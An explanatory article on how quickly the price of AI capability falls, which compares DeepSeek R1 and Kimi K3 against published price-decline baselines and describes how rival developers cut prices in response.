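# Cheap Frontier AI Models: Their Effect on the Pace of Deployment, and What Forecasters Have Learned from Capability Surprises

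## What is a cheap frontier model, and how fast do prices fall without one?

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the best general capability available at the time. Frontier models are usually expensive at launch, and the price of the same capability then falls as newer and smaller models catch up. Occasionally a developer makes a "cheap release", offering a near-frontier model at a small fraction of the going price for similar capability. Two examples, both from Chinese companies, are DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

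Both releases arrived in a market where the price of a given ability had been falling by a large factor every year. The size of the discount alone is therefore a poor guide to how unusual a model is. A model that offers the same ability at a tenth of last year's price may be on trend or even behind it. Only the part of the discount that exceeds the trend needs explaining.

### Tokens, weights and three kinds of cost

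Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Software sends requests to a model and receives answers through an API (application programming interface), and the seller charges per token. Sellers quote one price per million tokens of input and usually a higher one per million tokens of output. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain recordings, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $0.435 and $0.87. GPT-5.5 therefore costs about 11 times as much for input and 34 times as much for output. The overall gap depends on the assumed mix of the two. Analysts often assume three input tokens for every output token, which makes GPT-5.5 about 21 times as expensive.

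A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. If the developer publishes them, the model has open weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it and hosting companies can compete to sell access. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. Open models are often cheap, but a closed model can be cheaper. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives September 2026 prices of $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small closed model from Google, and $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM 5.3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

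Reports of a cheap release often confuse three amounts. The training cost is what the developer spends to produce the model, which the developer can spread over every later user. The serving cost is the cost of the hardware and electricity needed to answer a request. It recurs with every use, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, so the developer cannot spread it in the same way. The price is what the seller charges, which may give the seller a large margin or a loss.

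These amounts can move in opposite directions. The cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, while the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability has fallen. A low price therefore does not prove that a model is cheap to serve, nor does a low serving cost prove that it was cheap to train.

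Price per token also differs from price per task. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and the buyer pays for those tokens too. A model at half the price per token that uses three times as many tokens costs 50 per cent more for the same job. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI said in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that such models do better the more a user spends on running them, while the cost of any fixed level of performance drops quickly.

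### Price, frontier and use

A cheap release can lower prices, advance the frontier or increase deployment, and each effect needs separate evidence. The relevant price is for a fixed capability, measured as the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) at a given date. The frontier is the best score that any model reaches at any price. Deployment can be measured in tokens, spending, users or the share of firms that use AI. Its response to price is measured by price elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity for each one per cent fall in price.

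A cheap new model does not necessarily advance the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5.5, released three days later at about eight times the blended price, scored 158.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 could lower the price of an existing capability but could not advance the frontier. GPT-5.5 did advance it. Part of the price difference between the two April models therefore reflects Kimi's lower capability, and comparing their prices directly overstates the discount.

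### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published the most widely cited baseline in 2025. They took a score that a well-known model had reached, found the cheapest model at each later date that did at least as well, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price. For example, GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at a blended price of $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 had beaten that score at $0.12. On the fitted line, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across six benchmarks and several score levels, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of about 50.

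That range is less alarming than it looks, because its high end seems to be extrapolated from only seven months of data. At the low end, the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from $2.00 to $0.07 in 19 months, or about 9-fold a year on Epoch AI's fitted line. The high end seems to come from GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, where the data consist of four models. The fitted price falls about 53-fold over the seven months, which extrapolates to roughly 870-fold over a year. Epoch AI itself warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not persist, so forecasters should not count on a 900-fold drop over a full year.

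*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) found a much slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year at fixed benchmark performance. It attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the algorithmic factor at 3.22, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. While prices at fixed performance fell, the cost of running whichever model was at the frontier rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

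In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured the cost of tasks rather than tokens in *The Plunging Price of Thought*. They tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, counting all the tokens a model uses and assuming that the user always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. The cost fell 47 per cent a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. According to Pplware's account of their work, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a GPQA Diamond score equivalent to 81 per cent correct answers cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

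At the slow end stand two studies of list prices across the whole market. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into market tiers and found that prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, which is less than a factor of 2 a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index of the kind that statistical offices use for computers. The method is a regression,

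log *p* = α + βθ + δ,

where *p* is a model's list price in a given month, θ its capability as estimated from benchmark scores, β the premium that buyers pay for extra capability, and δ an effect for each month. The movement of δ is the change in price at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell about 40 per cent a year, a factor of 1.7. Other defensible ways of measuring capability gave factors between 1.4 and 2.4.

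Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish a decline, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 that Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The revised paper withdraws the per-task result in the first version, from August 2026. The per-task series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so the null result does not contradict the thirteenfold fall they reported.

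### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the gap between a factor of 1.7 and a factor of 50 comes from which prices the analyst tracks. Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues, and Emberson and Roodman track the lowest price at which any model passes a given test. Zhu tracks the average price of all listed models, whether or not anyone buys them. In Zhu's data the average list price rose slightly, and the whole quality-adjusted decline came from better models entering at similar prices. Customers' actual purchases lie somewhere between these two measures. For 56 models with recorded 2025 usage at one marketplace, a version of Zhu's index fell by a factor of about 7 a year unweighted and about 22 when weighted by tokens. This covers only one year and one marketplace, but it suggests that customers shift towards better-value models.

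The age of the capability matters nearly as much. Emberson and Roodman found that costs fall 66 per cent a quarter when a performance level is new and 32 per cent a quarter two years later, though the pattern was clear in only three of their five benchmarks. Over a year, those rates compound to declines of about 75-fold and 5-fold. Studies that include different mixes of new and old capabilities will therefore disagree even if their arithmetic is right. One explanation, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first developer to reach a new level can charge a premium until rivals arrive. Consistent with this, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that prices fell less and more uniformly among open-license models, whose hosts have less of a premium to lose, than in the market as a whole.

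When a price series is short and scattered, the choice of regression can affect the estimated rate of decline more than anything else. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, also on LessWrong, fitted the same results from the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot in three ways. The halving time was 2.43 months with ordinary regression, 1.41 months with orthogonal regression, and 1.03 months with time and cost swapped. At those rates, costs would fall by factors of about 31, 365 and 3,200 per year.

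One disagreement is harder to resolve. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest token from any model above a capability threshold, and found that it fell only by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the threshold. The main index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Progress may have shifted to using fewer tokens per task, which would not show up in a price per token, or the decline may really have slowed. The data are not enough to tell which. The answer matters for judging any release in the summer of 2026, because the same discount is more surprising when prices are flat than when they are falling.

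For a near-frontier release, the most suitable baseline is how fast the lowest available price falls for a recently achieved capability. This suggests that prices fall by a factor of roughly 10 to 75 a year, a range that includes the older median of 50. All of these figures rest on benchmarks, and developers can tune models to well-known tests, so some of the measured fall may reflect better test scores rather than better general ability. Users also don't switch to the cheapest model every week, so the prices they pay may fall more slowly.

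### How far open-weight models trail

Many cheap releases have open weights, and such models usually lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, but the difference is too small to show that the gap is widening. Kimi K2.6 roughly fits the pattern, since Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score five months earlier.

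How far open models lag depends on the test. On a benchmark of furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months. *How far behind are open models*, on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot train on, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the true lag could be closer to eight months than to four. But private tests can also overstate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through third-party hosts, and a host that serves a degraded copy makes the model look worse than it is.

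Over the four-month lag, the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 2.2 if prices drop 10-fold a year, and by a factor of 3.7 if they drop 50-fold. An open-weight model that matches a four-month-old closed model at a third of its launch price is therefore roughly in line with the usual decline, and no breakthrough is needed to explain it.

### Measuring how far a release is ahead of trend

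This reasoning can be made general. Suppose the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor *d* each year. If the last comparable offer cost *P*, the trend price *t* years later is *P*/*d*<sup>*t*</sup>. Now a release appears at that moment with a price of *P*/*r*, that is, *r* times cheaper. The trend would have reached this price after *T* years, where *d*<sup>*T*</sup> = *r*, so *T* = ln(*r*)/ln(*d*). Since *t* years have already passed, the release is ahead of trend by

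ln(*r*)/ln(*d*) − *t* years.

A negative result means the release is late. The result is zero when *r* equals *d*<sup>*t*</sup>, the discount that time alone would have produced. Stating the lead in years also lets readers compare it with advances in other technologies, where researchers call a jump worth many years of earlier progress a discontinuity.

Suppose a hypothetical release is 30 times cheaper than a comparable offer made three months earlier, so *r* = 30 and *t* = 0.25. With *d* = 50, the trend would take 0.87 years to cut the price 30-fold, so the release is 0.62 years (about seven months) ahead. With *d* = 10, the trend would take 1.48 years, so the lead is 1.23 years (about fifteen months).

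| Yearly fall, *d* | Basis | Trend reaches 1/30 of the price after | Lead of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 25 months | 22 months |
| 10 | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 18 months | 15 months |
| 13 | Emberson and Roodman, average | 16 months | 13 months |
| 50 | Epoch AI, 2025 median | 10 months | 7 months |
| 75 | Emberson and Roodman, new capabilities | 9 months | 6 months |

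The same event is half a year early or nearly two years early, depending on the baseline, and competent researchers disagree about the baseline. Errors in the discount matter less. If the release were really 15 times cheaper instead of 30, the lead would shrink by two months at *d* = 50 and by under four at *d* = 10. (Zhu's factor of 1.7 would give a lead of more than six years, but that index tracks the whole range of list prices and does not belong in this formula.) Analysts should choose *d* using data from before the release, since including the surprise in the trend line would make the surprise look smaller.

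The formula is also sensitive to the choice of the last comparable offer, because prices fall in steps. In Epoch AI's data, the cheapest model at GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond in late February 2024 was Mistral Large, at $6.00. A week later Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, a small budget model, at $0.50. With *r* = 12, *t* = 0.02 and *d* = 50, the formula puts Haiku seven months ahead of trend, the same as the invented release. The lead is this large because Mistral Large was expensive for its ability. Measured against the fitted line, Haiku was only about three months ahead. A lead of a few months is within the normal unevenness of this market.

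A release can lower the price once without changing how fast it falls afterwards. In May 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cut the lowest price to $0.13, more than five months ahead of the fitted line. The price then hardly moved, and by the time Phi 4 arrived in December at $0.12, the fitted line was already below that. Gemini 1.5 Flash had brought forward a price that the trend would have reached anyway. If the price had kept falling at its old rate from the new level, the five-month lead would have lasted. If the rate had also risen, the lead would have grown. A change from *d* = 10 to *d* = 20 adds ln(20)/ln(10) − 1 = 0.30 years, or almost four months, for every year that it continues. These three paths look the same on the day of a release, so forecasters need the following months' prices to distinguish them.

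## Was DeepSeek-R1 ahead of the trend?

DeepSeek-R1 was well ahead of the trend in price. In January 2025 it roughly matched the performance of OpenAI's o1 at about one twenty-seventh of the price, a discount that would normally have taken between ten months and two years to appear. Its training cost was closer to the trend, at least compared with the leading American companies. People who argued over R1 were often discussing different things, and some who saw it as a break with the past cared less about its price than about who had built it.

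### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a reported 100 to 150 engineers, released the general-purpose model V3 on 26 December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the company's own tests. V3 was also much cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *DeepSeek V3*. TechNode's *DeepSeek V3 ends promotional pricing updates API service rates* (2025) gives V3's introductory prices as $0.14 and $0.27, rising to $0.27 and $1.09 on 9 February.

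Specialists admired V3, but the wider reaction was muted. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* says this was because attention had moved to reasoning models. OpenAI had announced the first of its o1 models in September 2024. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which is V3 with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, and released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell products built on it (DeepSeek, 2025).

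R1 showed its full reasoning, whereas o1 hid most of it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, suspected that this was a main reason for the public attention R1 received. As R1 drew this attention, the share price of the chip maker Nvidia fell by about 17 per cent.

The short gap between the V3 and R1 releases makes DeepSeek look faster than it was. In V3's final training stage, DeepSeek copied reasoning patterns from a model in the R1 series, so it already had a working reasoning model before V3 came out.

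### What made the models cheap

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers are "mixture-of-experts" layers, each with 256 small networks called experts. For each token, the layer scores these experts and runs the eight best matches, plus one shared expert that is always used. V3 can therefore store as much as a very large model while doing the arithmetic of a much smaller one.

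The experts sit on different chips, so the system has to move data between them constantly. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that sending tokens to their experts could have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run, not counting the return trips or the backward pass, in which the model learns from its errors. DeepSeek's engineers avoided much of this delay by moving data while the chips were computing. They also arranged for experts on nearby chips to activate together. Even so, the chips seem to have reached only about 23 per cent of their theoretical maximum speed.

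DeepSeek also reduced the memory that V3 needs to generate text. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token and uses them to generate each new one. In a long conversation, this data can limit how many users a chip can serve. V3 uses a method called multi-head latent attention, which stores a much smaller compressed version and reconstructs what the model needs from it. This saves memory but requires extra arithmetic, which becomes significant beyond about 5,000 tokens.

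Finally, DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers take less memory and chips process them faster, but rounding errors can spoil the training. The V3 report claims to show for the first time that the method works on an extremely large model.

Most of these ideas had appeared in earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture-of-experts language models back to Google's GShard in 2020 and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. DeepSeek had published its own mixture-of-experts design in January 2024 and its compressed attention memory in mid-2024.

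R1's contribution was in the training that followed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) and without any worked examples from people. The training used problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics with a definite result or code that must pass tests. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer received a reward *r* for being correct and in the right format. The training algorithm then computed how much better each answer was than the rest of its group:

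*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training made answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason the method needs a strong base model such as V3. Comparing answers within a group also removes the need for a second large model, which an older method used to estimate how well each answer was going.

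R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. But its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

### What the $5.6 million covers

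The best-known number about DeepSeek, a training cost of about $5.6 million, is an estimate for V3's final run, though many people took it to be the cost of R1. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle long texts and 5,000 for the last stage. It multiplied the total, 2.788 million hours, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

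The number of hours is believable. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done that in the stated time at ordinary efficiency. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting and thought the figure was, if anything, high for a model of this design.

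Treating this figure as the cost of developing the model misled people. The V3 report excludes earlier research and the small experiments that test a design before the main run. The figure also omits salaries and any failed attempts at a full-size model. It prices the hardware at a rental rate, but a company that owns its chips must first buy them. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. V3's final run used about 4 per cent as many chips.

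DeepSeek published R1's own training cost only later in 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. At the same $2 an hour, the cost was $294,000, made up of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for preparing training examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. Adding V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million. The R1 figure is also incomplete, because the cost table omits the hours DeepSeek spent first testing the approach on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model with older chips. The table also has no line for the unsuccessful attempts described elsewhere in the supplement.

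Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, assuming that the model wrote 65,536 answers per training step, but it actually wrote 512. The estimate was still only about three times the actual cost, so the chips must have run much less efficiently at this stage than Epoch AI supposed. By either figure, adding reasoning to V3 cost far less than training V3.

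### R1's price against o1's

The *Nature* paper compares R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. The table below gives selected scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Task | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 75.7 | 71.5 |
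| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but was clearly behind in factual knowledge and code editing. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it used the o1 scores that OpenAI had reported. Developers also tend to publish results from tests that suit their models. Epoch AI still judged the two models comparable for most uses, with o1 probably a little better overall.

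For output tokens, o1 cost $60 per million and R1 $2.19, a ratio (*r*) of 27. The formula from the previous section, ln(*r*)/ln(*d*) − *t*, gives R1's lead over the trend. If the last comparable offer was the December version of o1, *t* is about five weeks. If R1 was only at the level of o1-preview, the weaker version that OpenAI had sold at the same price since September, *t* is about four months.

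| Yearly fall, *d* | Trend reaches R1's price after | Lead, counting from o1 | Lead, counting from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 months | 24 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| 50 | 10 months | 9 months | 6 months |

R1 was ahead of the trend in every case. But if prices fall 50-fold a year, it was nine months early, only slightly more than the seven months the same formula gives for Claude 3 Haiku, a release few people regard as historic.

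Part of the discount came from OpenAI's pricing. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI charged a large margin on o1 while DeepSeek sold R1 at close to the cost of serving it, and that this explained most of the price gap. Journalist Garrison Lovely's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever Reach Profitability* raised the same possibility about American developers in general. Second Thoughts was doubtful, because OpenAI had not seemed to take huge margins before and a 30-fold difference is a lot for margins to explain. DeepSeek's own prices suggest that it wasn't selling R1 at a loss to win customers. R1 has the same architecture as V3, so for texts of the same length, each token should cost about the same to produce, yet DeepSeek charged twice V3's regular price for R1.

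None of this matters to a buyer, and the baselines also track prices that include margins. The table therefore needs no correction to show how early the low price arrived, only to show how far ahead DeepSeek's technology was. If OpenAI could have sold o1 for a third of its price, for example, the comparable discount would be 9-fold and the leads in the third column would shrink to about 15, 10 and 6 months.

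OpenAI's next release is further evidence that o1 had been expensive for its capabilities. On 31 January, eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $4.40 per million output tokens, twice R1's price but less than a tenth of o1's. Before it came out, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Second Thoughts, had expected it to be better than R1. If o3-mini counts as a match for o1, the formula puts it 6 to 18 months ahead of trend as well. OpenAI may have lowered the price in response to R1, so the two releases are not fully independent. But it could hardly have served a model that cheaply on eleven days' notice unless it had already done most of the technical work. Measured against o3-mini, R1 was only about two and a half to five and a half months early.

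Second Thoughts reports a claim by the investor Deedy Das that Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking cost a seventh as much as R1 and was better in at least some ways.

### On the curve, or a break with it?

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3, which he considered the real innovation, was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve." He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling 4-fold a year. V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, so he expected it to be 3 to 4 times cheaper to train. He also judged V3 worse than those models, by enough to account for another factor of 2 in cost. A model that cost about an eighth as much to train would therefore have been on trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3 was probably no more than about 8 times cheaper.

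The argument is sound, but its inputs are uncertain enough to change the result. Under Amodei's assumptions, V3 was two to five months late if Sonnet cost $20 million, and three to six months early if it cost $50 million. His guess about V3's lower quality shifts the result by six months, and without it V3 would have been early at either cost. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, because he was a competitor and was arguing in his essay for keeping export controls on chips. Epoch AI, which had less at stake, reached a similar view and put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

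V3 was much more surprising to anyone who compared it with other open models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 405B had used 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and that V3 looked like the stronger model. Meta had released its model only five months earlier, so at Amodei's rate of 4-fold a year, V3 was about 16 months ahead of trend. Outsiders could see Meta's costs but not Anthropic's, which helps explain why V3 surprised many of them but looked ordinary to Amodei. Meta's model was therefore a poor guide to what the best developers could do.

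Others were surprised for a different reason. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says the $5.6 million figure challenged assumptions about the resources that frontier AI needs. On those assumptions, a small Chinese company with weaker chips should not have come close to OpenAI so soon, let alone given the result away. Second Thoughts asked why, if adding reasoning was so easy, none of the larger and richer companies had done it first. It answered that DeepSeek had a good team and was in more of a hurry than its rivals, and that OpenAI had already shown the approach worked, which spared others years of searching. V3's training data also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose.

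DeepSeek's training method was also a surprise. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that Amodei never mentioned R1-Zero. The team behind the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI had called it "significantly more important than R1" because it learned without human examples. It is unclear whether the large American companies already knew this would work, since they had not published their methods.

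Amodei accepted part of the argument that R1 broke from the trend. He wrote that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs, and that this mattered geopolitically. Both sides can be right, because R1 did little to show that training costs were falling faster than before, but it gave good reason to expect more companies to reach the frontier soon after its leaders and some of them to publish their weights.

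They disagreed more about whether this would last. Amodei thought several companies could build good reasoning models only because the method was new and still cheap to apply, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as training budgets grew. So far the followers have kept up better than he expected. R1 arrived a little over four months after o1-preview, and in May 2026 Epoch AI still put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

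## How do rival developers respond?

Rival developers usually respond to a cheap release by cutting the prices of their own smaller models. They have mostly left the prices of their best models alone, and there is little sign that they release new models sooner. It is hard to tell how much any one release contributes to the price cuts, because prices were falling anyway. In 2026, for example, OpenAI was already considering large price cuts five weeks before Kimi K3 came out.

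### Why a cheap rival lowers some prices and not others

When two companies sell identical products, buyers choose the cheaper one. Each seller can then gain by slightly undercutting the other, until the price reaches the cost of serving a customer. AI models are not identical, though, and switching between them takes work, because a company has to retest its software with the new model. Suppose a job done by model A is worth *v*<sub>A</sub> to a customer, the same job done by model B is worth *v*<sub>B</sub>, and switching costs *s*. The customer stays with A as long as

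*p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>B</sub> + (*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub>) + *s*,

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two prices. If the models are equally good and switching is free, A can charge no more than B. If A is much better at what the customer needs, the customer will stay even at many times B's price. A cheap rival therefore restrains A's price only through the customers who are close to switching.

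Suppose developer A has 100 customers and charges each $10 for a job that costs $1 to serve. A rival starts offering the job for $3. Twenty customers with simple work will leave unless A's price falls to $4, while the other 80 will stay at $10. If A holds its price, it earns 80 × $9 = $720. If it cuts the price to $4 for everyone, it earns 100 × $3 = $300. A does best by keeping the $10 model and offering the twenty a weaker one at $4, which can add 20 × $3 = $60 as long as the other 80 don't find the weaker model good enough. So a developer with several models should cut prices at the bottom of its range first.

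Some customers already divide their work this way. In June 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic's new Fable model cost about 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and that some companies were saving up to 95 per cent by keeping the most capable models for complex tasks.

Open weights also limit how high *p*<sub>B</sub> can go. The developer of a closed model can raise its price again later, but competing hosts of an open model sell nearly identical products, which pushes the price towards their serving cost plus any licence fee. That limit may still be high if the model needs a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

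A developer can also use its licence to earn money from other companies that host its open model. Moonshot's licence for K2, the previous generation, only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* explains that under K3's new licence, Moonshot can make deals with outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Moonshot had a reason to want such deals, because cloud companies were selling cheap subscriptions to open models and undercutting the developers who had made them, according to BestHub, a Chinese technology site.

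### China in 2024 and OpenAI after R1

China's price war of May 2024 is close to a textbook case of rivals responding to a low price by cutting their own. DeepSeek released V2, the predecessor of V3, on 6 May at 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Five days later Zhipu, now Z.ai, cut the price of its entry-level model from 5 yuan to 1 yuan. ByteDance launched its Doubao model on 15 May at 0.8 yuan for input. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and within hours Baidu made its two lightest models free. Tencent followed with a free model the next day.

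The order of events makes DeepSeek's influence hard to doubt. None of these companies could have copied V2's more efficient design in two weeks, so they must have cut prices mostly by accepting lower margins, subsidizing the service or passing on savings they had already made. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also sell cloud computing, and a free model can attract cloud customers. Baidu did not make its strongest model free, as one would expect if few of that model's customers were about to leave.

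R1 had a weaker effect on American prices. On 27 January 2025, a week after its release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases." OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but that was on schedule, since Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would ship in about two weeks. R1 may have affected who got the model, because Altman said on 23 January that free ChatGPT users would get it too.

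Flagship prices did not fall in the following months. OpenAI's next large model, GPT-4.5, cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 for output in February 2025, far more than o1. Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for its Opus models from March 2024 until November 2025. OpenAI did cut the price of o3, its main reasoning model, by 80 per cent in June 2025, which it attributed to more efficient serving. In August it launched GPT-5 at $1.25 and $10. Novyny.LIVE's *How GPT-5 could ignite an AI price war* contrasts this with Anthropic's Opus price. Almost seven months had passed since R1, long enough that a price fall of that size was due even without it.

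### Kimi K3 and the price war of 2026

Moonshot began selling K3 through its API on 16 July 2026. In *Model Drop* (2026), Handy AI lists the price as $3 for input and $15 for output, and interprets it as a sign that Moonshot no longer wanted to sell at a discount. K2 had cost $0.60 and $2.50 a year earlier, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*, so the input price rose fivefold and the output price sixfold.

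K3 was also less of a bargain than its reputation suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on sale a week earlier, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, that averages $11.25 per million, against $6 for K3. Even if K3 had fully matched Sol, the formula from the first section would put it only about two months ahead of trend if prices fall 50-fold a year, or about three months if they fall 10-fold. The bigger surprise was that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of a model this good. On launch day, Axios warned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early tests might overstate how reliable K3 was in real work.

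The price war had already begun by then. ensemble-learning's *API Price Comparison Table* (2026) lists a temporary 75 per cent discount on DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported on 11 June that OpenAI was considering cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them, but had not yet decided. K3 was one of three cheaper models released within eight days in July. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* lists the others as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceX's Grok 4.5, which cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

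OpenAI's first discounts began on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. They applied to Terra and Luna, the middle and smallest GPT-5.6 models, when developers bought them through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Three days later, OpenAI also cut its own list prices.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per million tokens, input / output |
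|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 goes on general sale | Sol $5 / $30; Terra $2.50 / $15; Luna $1 / $6 |
| 16 July | K3 goes on sale through Moonshot's API | $3 / $15 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights; Terra and Luna are half price on OpenRouter until 14 August | Terra $1.25 / $7.50; Luna $0.50 / $3 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts its list prices | Terra $2 / $12; Luna $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 17 August | Sol is half price through some resellers | $2.50 / $15 |
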